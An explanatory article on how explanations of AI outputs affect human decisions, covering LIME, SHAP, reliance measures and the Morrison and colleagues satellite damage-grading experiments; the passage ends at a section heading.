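# Explaining AI outputs to human decision-makers: explanation strategies and their effects on decisions

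## What is an explanation of an AI output, and how is its effect on a decision measured?

An explanation of an AI output is information given with the output about why the system produced it or why a person should believe it. Explanations matter most where an AI advises and a person makes the final decision, as in radiology, disaster relief and fact-checking. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop and test explanations in the hope that people who see the grounds for a piece of advice will accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Testing this requires examining people's decisions, because people can like an explanation, and it can describe the model correctly, without their decisions improving.

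Suppose an analyst compares two satellite photographs of a house, one taken before a hurricane and one after, and must grade the damage as "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" or "destroyed". An AI has graded the same pair as "major damage". Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) used this task for their experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, partly because lay people can learn it quickly and partly because damage grading delays relief work after disasters.

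The label is the AI advice. The analyst would have said "minor damage", and the label alone gives her no way to settle the disagreement. An explanation might, whether it is a coloured patch over one corner of the roof or a short text. One participant who graded such images for Morrison and colleagues wrote, "The building has roof damage. Probably a hurricane came and hit it." This is a causal story, which is one explanation strategy, or kind of reasoning that an explanation can use. Someone using a different strategy could defend the same grade by comparing the roof before and after the damage.

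### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a weight for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME removes random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms in which sneezing and headache have weights in favour of flu and the absence of fatigue has a weight against it. For images, LIME removes parts by greying out patches of similar pixels.

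In symbols, let f be the model, g the simple stand-in for it, z an altered copy, z′ the list of parts that the copy keeps, and π(z) the closeness of the copy to the original. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

while g may use at most K parts. The cap K exists for the sake of the reader, since nobody can take in hundreds of weights.

SHAP, another attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint gain. It weights each part of the input by its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Suppose a damage model puts the probability of "destroyed" at 0.2 without the roof or the surrounding ground, 0.6 with the roof alone, 0.5 with the ground alone, and 0.8 with both. The roof adds 0.4 when added first and 0.3 when added second, so its weight is 0.35. The same calculation gives the ground a weight of 0.25, and the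 two weights add up to the full rise of 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

A saliency map is a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the output. Many methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the values at each location changed slightly. On the analyst's screen, the map might highlight the collapsed corner of the roof, but it might also highlight the swimming pool, because the regions that affected the output need not be the ones that show damage. Marking where the evidence of damage lies is a separate task called localization.

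Explanations by similar examples show people cases that the system treats as close to the present one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people a plate of food, an AI's recommendation on whether fat made up more than a given percentage of its nutrients, and four pictures of plates that the AI grouped with it. One plate held churros with chocolate, and comparing it with the four pictures showed that the AI had mistaken the churros for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error that attribution weights would not have exposed as plainly.

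A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the roof had been intact, the label would have been "no damage". A written reason is free text in support of the output, such as the hurricane sentence, which a person wrote. Language models now write such reasons on request, and some also generate a chain of thought, which is text that sets out intermediate steps before the answer.

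All of these explain one output, so researchers call them local. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over the whole range of its inputs. The two serve different decisions, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe as trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer who sees a few explanations like that should not release the classifier. Someone deciding a single case learns something narrower, because LIME's weights hold only for inputs close to that case, and a symptom that counted heavily for one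 patient may count for nothing with the next.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three things people can mean when they call an explanation good. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable people find the explanation. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether it helps people achieve their goals, such as making more accurate decisions.

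An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to write the explanations for one condition of an experiment on spotting deceptive reviews. The prompt asked ChatGPT to explain, in fewer than fifty words, why a given review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The prompt included the verdict but nothing about how a classifier had reached it, so the explanation could match the classifier's actual grounds only by luck. The explanation could still be useful if it directed the reader to something in the review that she could check. The same is true of the human explanations that Morrison and colleagues later passed off as an AI's.

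The newsgroup classifier is the opposite case. The weights on "Posting" and "Host" described it correctly but look absurd, and that absurdity is useful because a reader is better off with an explanation that looks bad when the advice is wrong. This is a reason to be suspicious of plausibility as a goal in itself.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe the steps by which an explanation method can benefit someone. The method provides information, a person uses it to understand something, and that understanding serves one of her goals. Context affects both how well the information produces understanding and how well the understanding serves the goal. They distinguish users, developers, deployers, regulators and the people a decision affects. A heatmap that helps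 a developer find a bug may not help a radiologist with a patient waiting. The researchers also collected more than a hundred publications that recommend explanations for achieving various goals, and found that most asserted the benefit without testing it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the strictest account of usefulness. It starts from a decision problem that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the person, and a payoff for each combination of state and action. For example, a physician deciding on a biopsy gets one payoff if she operates on a patient who has the disease, another if she operates on one who does not, and a third if she leaves the patient alone. The behavioural value of an explanation is the causal effect of providing it on the payoff from people's decisions. This definition does not consider how faithful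 the explanation is or what anyone thinks of it.

Their framework has a consequence that is odd at first sight. Let R stand for the highest expected payoff that an ideal reasoner could get from the information in brackets, with x for the case, ŷ for the AI's output and z for the explanation. Then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because the method computes z from x and ŷ, so z contains no information about the world beyond what they contain. She also already knows how images and damage go together, so a sentence describing what flood damage looks like would not help her. Real people sometimes overlook the waterline, or see it and fail to infer damage. This kind of explanation can help them only by making up for such failures, and a designer who can't say which failure it addresses has little reason to expect a benefit.

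Guo and colleagues calculated this using a set of hospital records and chest radiographs. Perfect use of the information in each case would raise the payoff by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over what base rates alone allow. They then computed how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. Similar and contrasting examples offered a larger gain than LIME or SHAP, but all four offered far less than the case itself. The calculation involved no people, so it gives an upper limit on how much the explanations could help in that setting but doesn't measure their actual effect on decisions. It suggests that a physician who reads the explanation instead of the radiograph loses most of the useful information.

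### Why trust ratings and prediction tests are poor substitutes

Decisions are difficult to measure, and researchers have often measured something easier, most commonly trust. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is whether people act on the advice. A person can have one without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but still concludes that following him is her best option. She could also trust him in general and think him wrong today. In their own experiment, explanations barely changed trust in the AI (4.45 on a seven-point scale without them and 4.40 with them), but they did change how participants responded to its advice.

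Another substitute is to test whether people can predict the AI's decision from the explanation. This assumes that people who can do so understand the AI and will use it well. Buçinca and colleagues checked both substitutes against real decisions, using the plates of food to compare two kinds of explanation. One showed the four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, from which the reader could infer the fat content.

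In the proxy task, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made the nutritional judgement themselves with the AI's recommendation available. Of these, 65 also saw explanations, and each of them saw both kinds in turn. The AI was simulated and designed to be wrong on a quarter of the plates.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
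|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding with the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding with the AI: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding with the AI: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Participants in that test rated the similar plates more highly, and 62% said they would rather work with the AI that showed them. Among people making their own decisions, however, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% called them more helpful. Yet when the AI was wrong about a plate, they gave the right answer much less often with the ingredient lists, so a team that chose its explanation by asking them would have picked the one that left them worse at catching errors.

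The team would not have noticed the problem from the overall score either. With three right recommendations for every wrong one, the figures in the table average about 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredient lists, which hides the large difference on the wrong recommendations. Any evaluation that pools right and wrong advice can hide such a difference, and the risk is greater with a better AI because its errors make up less of the total.

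The participants were only 65 crowd workers judging meals, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. One comparison of two explanations proves that the substitutes can favor the wrong one, but not how often they do. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the result reversed because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI but can ignore it when judging the plate, a concern that could apply to other tasks too. When eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, eight preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had.

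### Answer, advice, answer again

Measuring how advice affects a decision requires knowing what the person would have decided without it. In the standard design, the analyst therefore grades the house alone, sees the AI's grade with or without an explanation, and then gives a final grade. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this design to psychological research on human advice, where the decision-maker is the "judge" and the source of advice is the "advisor". It dates the design's surge in AI research to around 2020.

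The analyst's first answer helps show whether she followed the AI when her final answer agrees with it. Suppose her final grade and the AI's grade are both "major damage", and both are right. She may have followed the AI, or she may have thought so all along. Schemmer and colleagues argue that cases where the first answer already matched the advice cannot count as either kind of reliance, and they exclude them. Four outcomes remain for cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

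| First answer | AI advice | Person follows the advice | Person keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row yields a ratio.

Relative AI reliance is the fraction of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right.

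Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept her initial answer, among all cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who copies the AI every time has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice case by case, so it requires a high score on both. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, because some of an AI's errors have no pattern that a person could recognise.

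Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 199 participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts, while the other also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced each verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, and relative self-reliance was 71.9% without and 69.5% with. The researchers concluded that highlights reduced under-reliance without making participants follow the AI indiscriminately, since that would have significantly lowered relative self-reliance. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. The gain in relative AI reliance had a p-value of 0.05, and the experiment was too small to distinguish the slight drop in self-reliance from no change.

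Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's output also makes people think about the case. Buçinca and colleagues report that people in an earlier experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen performed best under that condition. Experiments with this design therefore probably understate over-reliance in workplaces where the AI's label appears together with the image and analysts don't have to answer first.

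### A worked example

Suppose the analyst has 100 houses to judge and, to keep things simple, only two possible answers, damaged or undamaged. The AI is right on 80. Working alone, she is right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, so on 70 in all. That leaves 20 houses where she is first wrong and the AI is right, 10 where she is first right and the AI is wrong, and 10 where both are wrong. Assume that advice changes nothing where the two agree. Her final score is then

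60 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance).

When she sees only the AI's label, she adopts 10 of its 20 corrections and keeps 6 of the 10 right answers that it contradicts. Explanations X and Y change these numbers as follows.

| | Advice alone | With explanation X | With explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected, of 20 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Right first answers kept, of 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
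| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Final right answers, of 100 | 76 | 78 | 80 |

Explanation X raises her accuracy by two points but makes her worse at rejecting wrong advice, which is what explanations are meant to help with. Of the ten houses where she was right and the AI was wrong, she now gives in to the AI on eight, up from four. X would still look like a success if only accuracy were reported. Her accuracy rises only because the AI's advice would correct her twice as often as it would mislead her here, so deferring more helps on balance. With a weaker AI, the same change in behaviour would lower her accuracy. Explanation Y improves both ratios, which a general shift towards or away from the AI could not do.

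Only Y brings the analyst's score up to the AI's 80, and nothing in the table exceeds that. Complementary performance, which some papers call synergy, means that person and AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues write the condition as P(person with AI) > max(P(person), P(AI)), and their own participants did not meet it. The analyst in the example would need 81 right answers to meet it. She would also score 80 if she stopped looking at the photographs and copied every AI label. Y gives her the same total with fewer of the AI's mistakes and more of her own, and whether that is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

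*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes as a benchmark the best result that can be achieved by combining the person's own answer with the AI's recommendation. If she knows only whether the two agree, the best rule here is to follow the AI whenever they disagree, because it is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The benchmark is then 80 again. To score above 80, up to a maximum of 90, she has to distinguish those 20 disagreements from the 10 in which the AI is wrong. For that she needs some sign, in the photograph or in the explanation, that the AI is wrong about this particular house. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing to the same degree doesn't give her one.

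Explanations like X appear in real data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features, and that relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. The intervals are wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall. An explanation can be safer than another explanation and still riskier than none, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from the plates of food, where examples protected better against error than ingredient lists did.

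A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), has the same problem in a milder form. Written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI fused its different types of input into one piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave the advice in decomposed form. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice was about as large when the advice was wrong as when it was right. The paper therefore warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because a small general rise in compliance produces such a gain whenever the AI is right more often than not.

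### What researchers measure now

Reporting over-reliance and under-reliance separately is becoming more common but is not yet standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty collected a first answer before showing the advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, so researchers have adopted these measures quickly since their introduction in 2023.

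The review sorts the experiments by what they count as reliance. Ten take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view and compare final answers with the advice, regardless of the person's first answer. In the worked example, the analyst, given advice alone, agrees with wrong advice on 14 houses out of 20. On the traditional view, all 14 are over-reliance, although she had made the same mistake unaided on ten of them and the advice misled her on only four. Another ten experiments take the view of Schemmer and colleagues and count only cases where the first answer disagreed with the advice. The remaining two also start from the first answer but include agreements, and class each combination by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance rates from different groups of experiments are therefore not comparable, even where the tasks are alike.

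The 22 are also a favourable selection. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and dropped studies that had measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching, so practice across the field is presumably less rigorous. Even in this selection, twenty experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. About half acknowledged that their participants lacked both the expertise and the stakes of the people who would do the task in practice.

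Both ratios also apply only when the advice is a single answer that is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it. This limit matters more as language models do more of the advising. A damage grade is a single answer, but a two-page draft of a damage report may have some sentences that are right and others that are wrong, and an analyst may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and delete the rest. Raees and Papangelis list measures for advice like this draft among the things the field still lacks.

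## How do people explain their own visual judgements?

People explaining a visual judgement usually point to a few visible things and argue from them. They rarely describe how they reached the judgement, and experiments suggest that they often can't. Both tendencies matter to designers who want AI systems to explain themselves the way people do. To test that idea, Morrison and colleagues collected explanations from people who had graded damaged buildings, then showed the explanations to other people as if an AI had written them.

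### What people give and expect

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and remains the usual starting point for research on human explanation in AI. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken, and the right answer depends on that alternative. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either.

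A contrast also makes explaining easier. In Miller's running example, a system labels a picture "spider" and a user asks why it didn't choose "beetle". The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and the system can leave out the eyes, wings and stinger.

People can ask at least two contrastive questions about satellite images of a damaged house. One compares times (why does the house have no roof now when it had one last month?) and the other compares labels (why is the grade "major damage" rather than "minor damage"?). An analyst who disagrees with an AI about the grade needs an answer to the second question. Comparing the before and after images answers it only if the comparison also shows how much has changed.

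Miller also finds that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes from a very large number, and that cognitive biases influence the selection. They prefer causes to probabilities, so a statistical generalisation leaves them unsatisfied unless a causal explanation comes with it. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the speaker fits the explanation to what she thinks the listener believes. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP do little of this. They list influences, and Miller argues that a lay reader given a list of causes would still have to make her own explanation from it.

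However, people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how well they have understood it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers and helicopters. People gave high ratings at first, then lowered them after having to explain step by step how the devices worked. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and something similar occurs with AI. In an experiment by Greta Warren and colleagues, an AI predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, but both kinds improved their predictions of the AI's output equally.

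People also tend to discount a cause when they know of another that could explain the same effect. Someone who thinks the sprinkler wet the lawn drops that idea after hearing that it rained overnight, although both could be true. Similarly, a reader who is told that a hurricane stripped a roof might discount the hurricane if she suspects that builders were already replacing the roof.

### Should AI explanations imitate human ones?

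The argument for imitating human explanations starts with Miller's complaint that most researchers rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is, though the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person. People also attribute human traits to machines, so they probably expect machines to explain themselves as people do. For images, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues argue in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* that heatmaps are of little value to users unfamiliar with deep learning. They want systems to give the kinds of explanations that experts give to one another, to apprentices and to novices.

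*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to train a model on human reasons. Twelve people thought aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and then matched their remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules for which sentences fit which situation and move, and used it to generate training sentences. A neural network learned to produce a sentence from a move and the states of the game before and after it. On examples held back from training, it gave a fitting reason 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always giving the map's most common reason would have been right 17% to 20% of the time.

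Another 53 people watched three robots perform the same task in identical ways. One gave reasons in the style of the players, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants found the robot that gave reasons the most satisfying, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". They didn't have to decide whether to follow a robot's advice, so the experiment can't show that the reasons would help people make that decision. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) looks back on the Frogger work and describes its first phase as proof that generating such reasons was technically feasible.

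The main objection is that a human-style reason may have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the word "rationalization" for that reason. Miller similarly distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. He also allows that a system built to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one. Such a system's goal differs from that of the reader, who wants to understand the decision.

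The reasons people give for their own judgements may not be the real ones. In the first experiment on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then held the photograph while they explained their choice. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported only 13% of the swaps, and in most of the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some of those reasons cited features found only in the face they had rejected. The reasons for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, so a listener would have had little chance of telling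 them apart.

The 13% figure probably understates how much people notice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a swap without reporting it, which would weaken the claim that they are blind to their own choices. The evidence does less to support the reasons people give, because someone who half notices the swap and still praises the face she didn't choose isn't reporting why she chose the other one.

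*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) argues against treating human explanations as a gold standard. People can give the right answer without being able to explain it. Most drivers, for example, know the car will start when they turn the key, but few could say why. Everyday explanations also leave out most of the steps, and people readily explain wrong answers, so a fluent explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. Tan was writing about text, but his argument applies at least as strongly to pictures, because so much of a visual judgement happens before people put it into words.

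In *Explanation Strategies for Image Classification in Humans vs. Current Explainable AI*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that people's attention ranged more widely over an image when they had to explain its label than when they only had to classify it. Some focused on the main object and gave more conceptual reasons, while others explored the image and gave more visual ones. So the region someone marks while explaining may not be the one they looked at while deciding.

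*Human-friendly Explanations*, a textbook chapter based on Miller's survey, recommends giving one to three short reasons to lay people and people in a hurry. Someone who is debugging a model, or who is legally required to list every influence on a decision, needs the complete attribution, which human-style explanations don't provide.

Given these objections, an AI's explanation isn't faithful just because it resembles a human one. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, though, so the objections don't rule out imitating human explanations.

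### The damage-grading task

Morrison and colleagues took their images from xBD, a public dataset that Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues built for training damage-assessment models (*xBD*, 2019). It covers 19 disasters and contains 850,736 building outlines. Annotators outlined the buildings on photographs taken before each disaster, then graded the damage on photographs taken afterwards. Experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the US disaster agency FEMA checked random samples, found 2% to 3% of the grades wrong and corrected them. The dataset is still widely used, and is the main benchmark in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026).

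The four grades come from a scale that Gupta and colleagues devised with disaster agencies to cover every type of disaster.

| Grade | Signs, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burn marks or damage to structure or shingles |
| Minor damage | Partly burnt, water around the structure, parts of the roof missing, visible cracks |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof, or water or mud surrounding the building |
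| Destroyed | Scorched, completely collapsed, partly or wholly under water or mud, or gone |

The differences between damage grades are fairly clear for wind, but the signs of minor and major flood damage are almost the same. Gupta and colleagues concede that such general descriptions of damage produce some noise in the labels. No explanation could reliably show a reader which of those two grades a flooded house should have.

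The flood criteria also include a building's surroundings, according to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*. Someone who writes "Flooding has completely surrounded many of these structures" is therefore applying the scale, though they seem to be describing the scenery. After an earthquake, the state of the neighbourhood is only indirect evidence about one house, and a model that relies on it will misjudge houses whose condition differs from that of their neighbours. Researchers have built a test set for this problem by blending single damaged buildings into pictures of undamaged districts, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

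### Sixty people explain their grades

For the first study, Morrison and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The researchers used only images that showed one damaged building, or several with the same damage grade, so that each image had a single correct grade.

Training took about 13 minutes and consisted of 27 pairs of images in three rounds of nine. In the first round, participants could reveal the location of the damage by moving the cursor over the image. In the second they could also zoom and pan, and in the third they had to find the damage without the clue. The system showed them which grades were wrong, and they had to correct these before moving on.

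In the main session, participants saw ten pairs of photographs from before and after a disaster, with each pair shown side by side. Four pairs were from hurricanes, three from floods, two from wildfires and one from an earthquake. For each pair, participants chose a grade, marked their evidence with a pen, a pin or simple shapes, and attached a note to each mark. A "mirror" tool copied a mark onto the same spot in the other photograph. Finally, participants wrote an overall explanation of the grade. The researchers told them that other participants would see their explanations, and that the goal was to "convince the other participants that your judgment of damage is correct".

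Two researchers read the answers separately and noted the strategies they saw, and the team condensed these notes into a list of codes. Two team members then went through all the answers and assigned at least one code to each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They found six strategies. The last column of the table adds up how many labels each coder gave within a strategy, over 600 answers.

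| Strategy | How it supports the grade | Example | Labels, by coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Causal story | Links the damage to a disaster | "Since the structure seems to be underwater, there must have been a flood" | 88 and 57 |
| B. Before-and-after comparison | Says what changed between the photographs | "The structure is no longer there" | 510 and 519 |
| C. Affected part | Marks the damaged part, not necessarily with a comparison | An outline around a damaged section of roof | 65 and 46 |
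| D. Extent of damage to the building | Estimates how much has gone, or whether repair is possible | "Approximately half of the building was collapsed" | 127 and 116 |
| E. Reasons for doubt | Says why the grade may be wrong | "It's hard to tell due to the shadow" | 37 and 28 |
| F. Damage across the scene | Counts damaged structures or describes the surroundings | "All trees have been damaged or destroyed" | 114 and 119 |

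The coders agreed closely about B, D and F but much less about A, a label one coder used about a third less often than the other. This disagreement matters because A had the most striking results in the second study. Morrison and colleagues reduced the problem by reusing only answers whose strategy both coders agreed on.

Causal stories also vary. In some, participants reasoned from the disaster to the damage, for example that a building had probably suffered because there were signs of flooding. In others, they took the damage for granted and explained its cause, as in the sentence about the hurricane that hit the roof. Both coders found more of the second kind (50 versus 30 for one coder, 34 versus 21 for the other). Such a story gives the reader no direct reason to choose "major" over "minor", though she can check whether it fits the picture. A few participants described longer chains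 of events, in which a fire broke out, turned out to be a wildfire, and left only the outline of a building.

Strategy D relates most directly to the grade, because the scale is largely about how much of a building remains. Even with D, a few participants applied a criterion that isn't in the scale, giving a lower grade because the building looked repairable.

The answers were less complete than the table suggests. In *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI*, an earlier workshop paper on the same 60 people, Shin, Holstein and colleagues (2021) report that 77 of the 600 assessments (12.8%) came with no explanation. They also observe that participants often combined evidence from the building and its surroundings into one coherent story. The paper presents the strategies as inspiration for AI explanations but leaves open whether they would help disaster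 analysts.

### What the set-up encouraged

Comparison (B) was the most common strategy for all ten pairs. Morrison and colleagues caution that the display may have caused this, since two photographs side by side invite comparison. The mirror tool and the training must have encouraged it too, since the researchers had designed the training as an exercise in detecting change. The count is therefore weak evidence of how people would explain a single image, such as one chest radiograph. Morrison and colleagues also state explicitly that it does not show whether comparisons help a reader.

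The second study used only A, B, D and F, because C and E were so rare, at roughly 10% of assessments, that the researchers could not find a good example to show for some pairs of images.

Losing C probably mattered little, because marking the damaged part is close to localization, which the second study tested anyway. Losing E mattered more, because it is the only one of the six strategies meant to give an analyst a sign that the AI is wrong about a particular house. An analyst who reads one participant's comment, "It's hard to tell due to the shadow," learns where to look and that the grade may be wrong. Another participant remarked that new buildings seemed to have gone up between the two photographs, which could make a comparison between them misleading. It's unclear whether readers would use such warnings well, since they might also reject good advice that came with a doubt attached.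 The second study couldn't answer this, because its supposed AI never explained why its grade might be wrong.

The instruction to convince others may partly explain why E was rare, since someone trying to win an argument has little reason to volunteer its weak points. Tan shows how much such wording can vary in research on sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive or negative. One team asked people to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, and another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. These are different questions, so their answers aren't interchangeable. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific prompt about who would read the explanations might have changed the mix of strategies. I expect that asking people to help the next person judge whether the grade is right would have produced more doubt and perhaps more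 of D.

 

Participants were under limited pressure to persuade, since the one-dollar bonus went to the quarter with the most accurate grades and nobody earned anything for being convincing. Their explanations are still closer to advocacy than to a colleague's notes. The participants also had only 13 minutes of training, whereas Pazzani and colleagues proposed imitating experts. A disaster analyst might look around a building for pieces displaced from it, one of the signs that specialists described to Morrison and colleagues, and might be readier to say when an image is too poor to grade.

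Participants explained their wrong grades under the same instruction as their right ones, and during the main session they could not know which were which. For two of the ten pairs, one from a flood and one from the Mexico City earthquake, none of the 60 participants marked the damaged building correctly. They had only been told to mark evidence for the grade, so some may have marked the surroundings on purpose. Participants still wrote explanations for these pairs, and the second study presented some of those explanations as coming from an AI that had made a mistake.

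## What happened when human explanations were presented as the AI's?

People shown a wrong damage grade were better at resisting it when it came with a causal explanation than with any other kind. Morrison and colleagues report this as a main result of their second study, and later researchers repeat it as a general finding. But it is based on fifteen people looking at one image of a burnt-down house. That image was among the easiest in the set to grade, which may account for the result as well as the causal explanation does.

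### Five answers about each house

Shin and colleagues had left open whether the ways people explain damage would help others judge it. To test this, Morrison and colleagues recruited another 60 people through Prolific on the same terms as in the first study, excluding anyone who had taken part in it. They received the same kind of training in damage grading, then a walk-through of the screens they would use. The top-scoring half received a one-dollar bonus.

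The supposed AI's grades, marks and explanations all came from participants in the first study. This let the researchers test kinds of explanation before anyone had built a system to generate them. To keep the strategies separate, they chose answers that each used only one strategy. A team member then compared the marks in the answers with the true position of the damaged building.

The chosen answers formed four scenarios. In three, the AI's grade was right, and its mark covered all, part, or none of the damaged building. In the fourth, the grade was wrong. Each participant saw four pairs of photographs, one per scenario, in random order and with a different strategy each time. The strategies rotated across four groups of fifteen participants, so fifteen people saw each combination of strategy and scenario.

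For each pair, the participant went through five stages:

1. The two photographs alone.
2. The same photographs with the AI's grade.
3. The AI's marks on the photographs.
4. Short written notes on the marks.
5. An overall explanation of the grade.

At every stage, participants chose a grade, placed a pin on the damage and rated their confidence. From the second stage on, they also rated how helpful the new information was and could leave a comment.

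This is the answer-advice-answer design with the advice split into layers. Stage 2 shows what the bare grade does, so the change from stage 2 to stage 5 should show what the explanation adds. If P₂ and P₅ are the shares of people with the right grade at those stages, the effect of an explanation is

P₅ − P₂.

Morrison and colleagues used this difference as their main measure, for both the grade and the position of the pin. Because no group answered the same question five times without an explanation, a person who changed her mind only because she looked again counts as influenced by the explanation. Comparing strategies with one another removes this problem only if a second look has the same effect on every image.

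### Resisting a wrong grade

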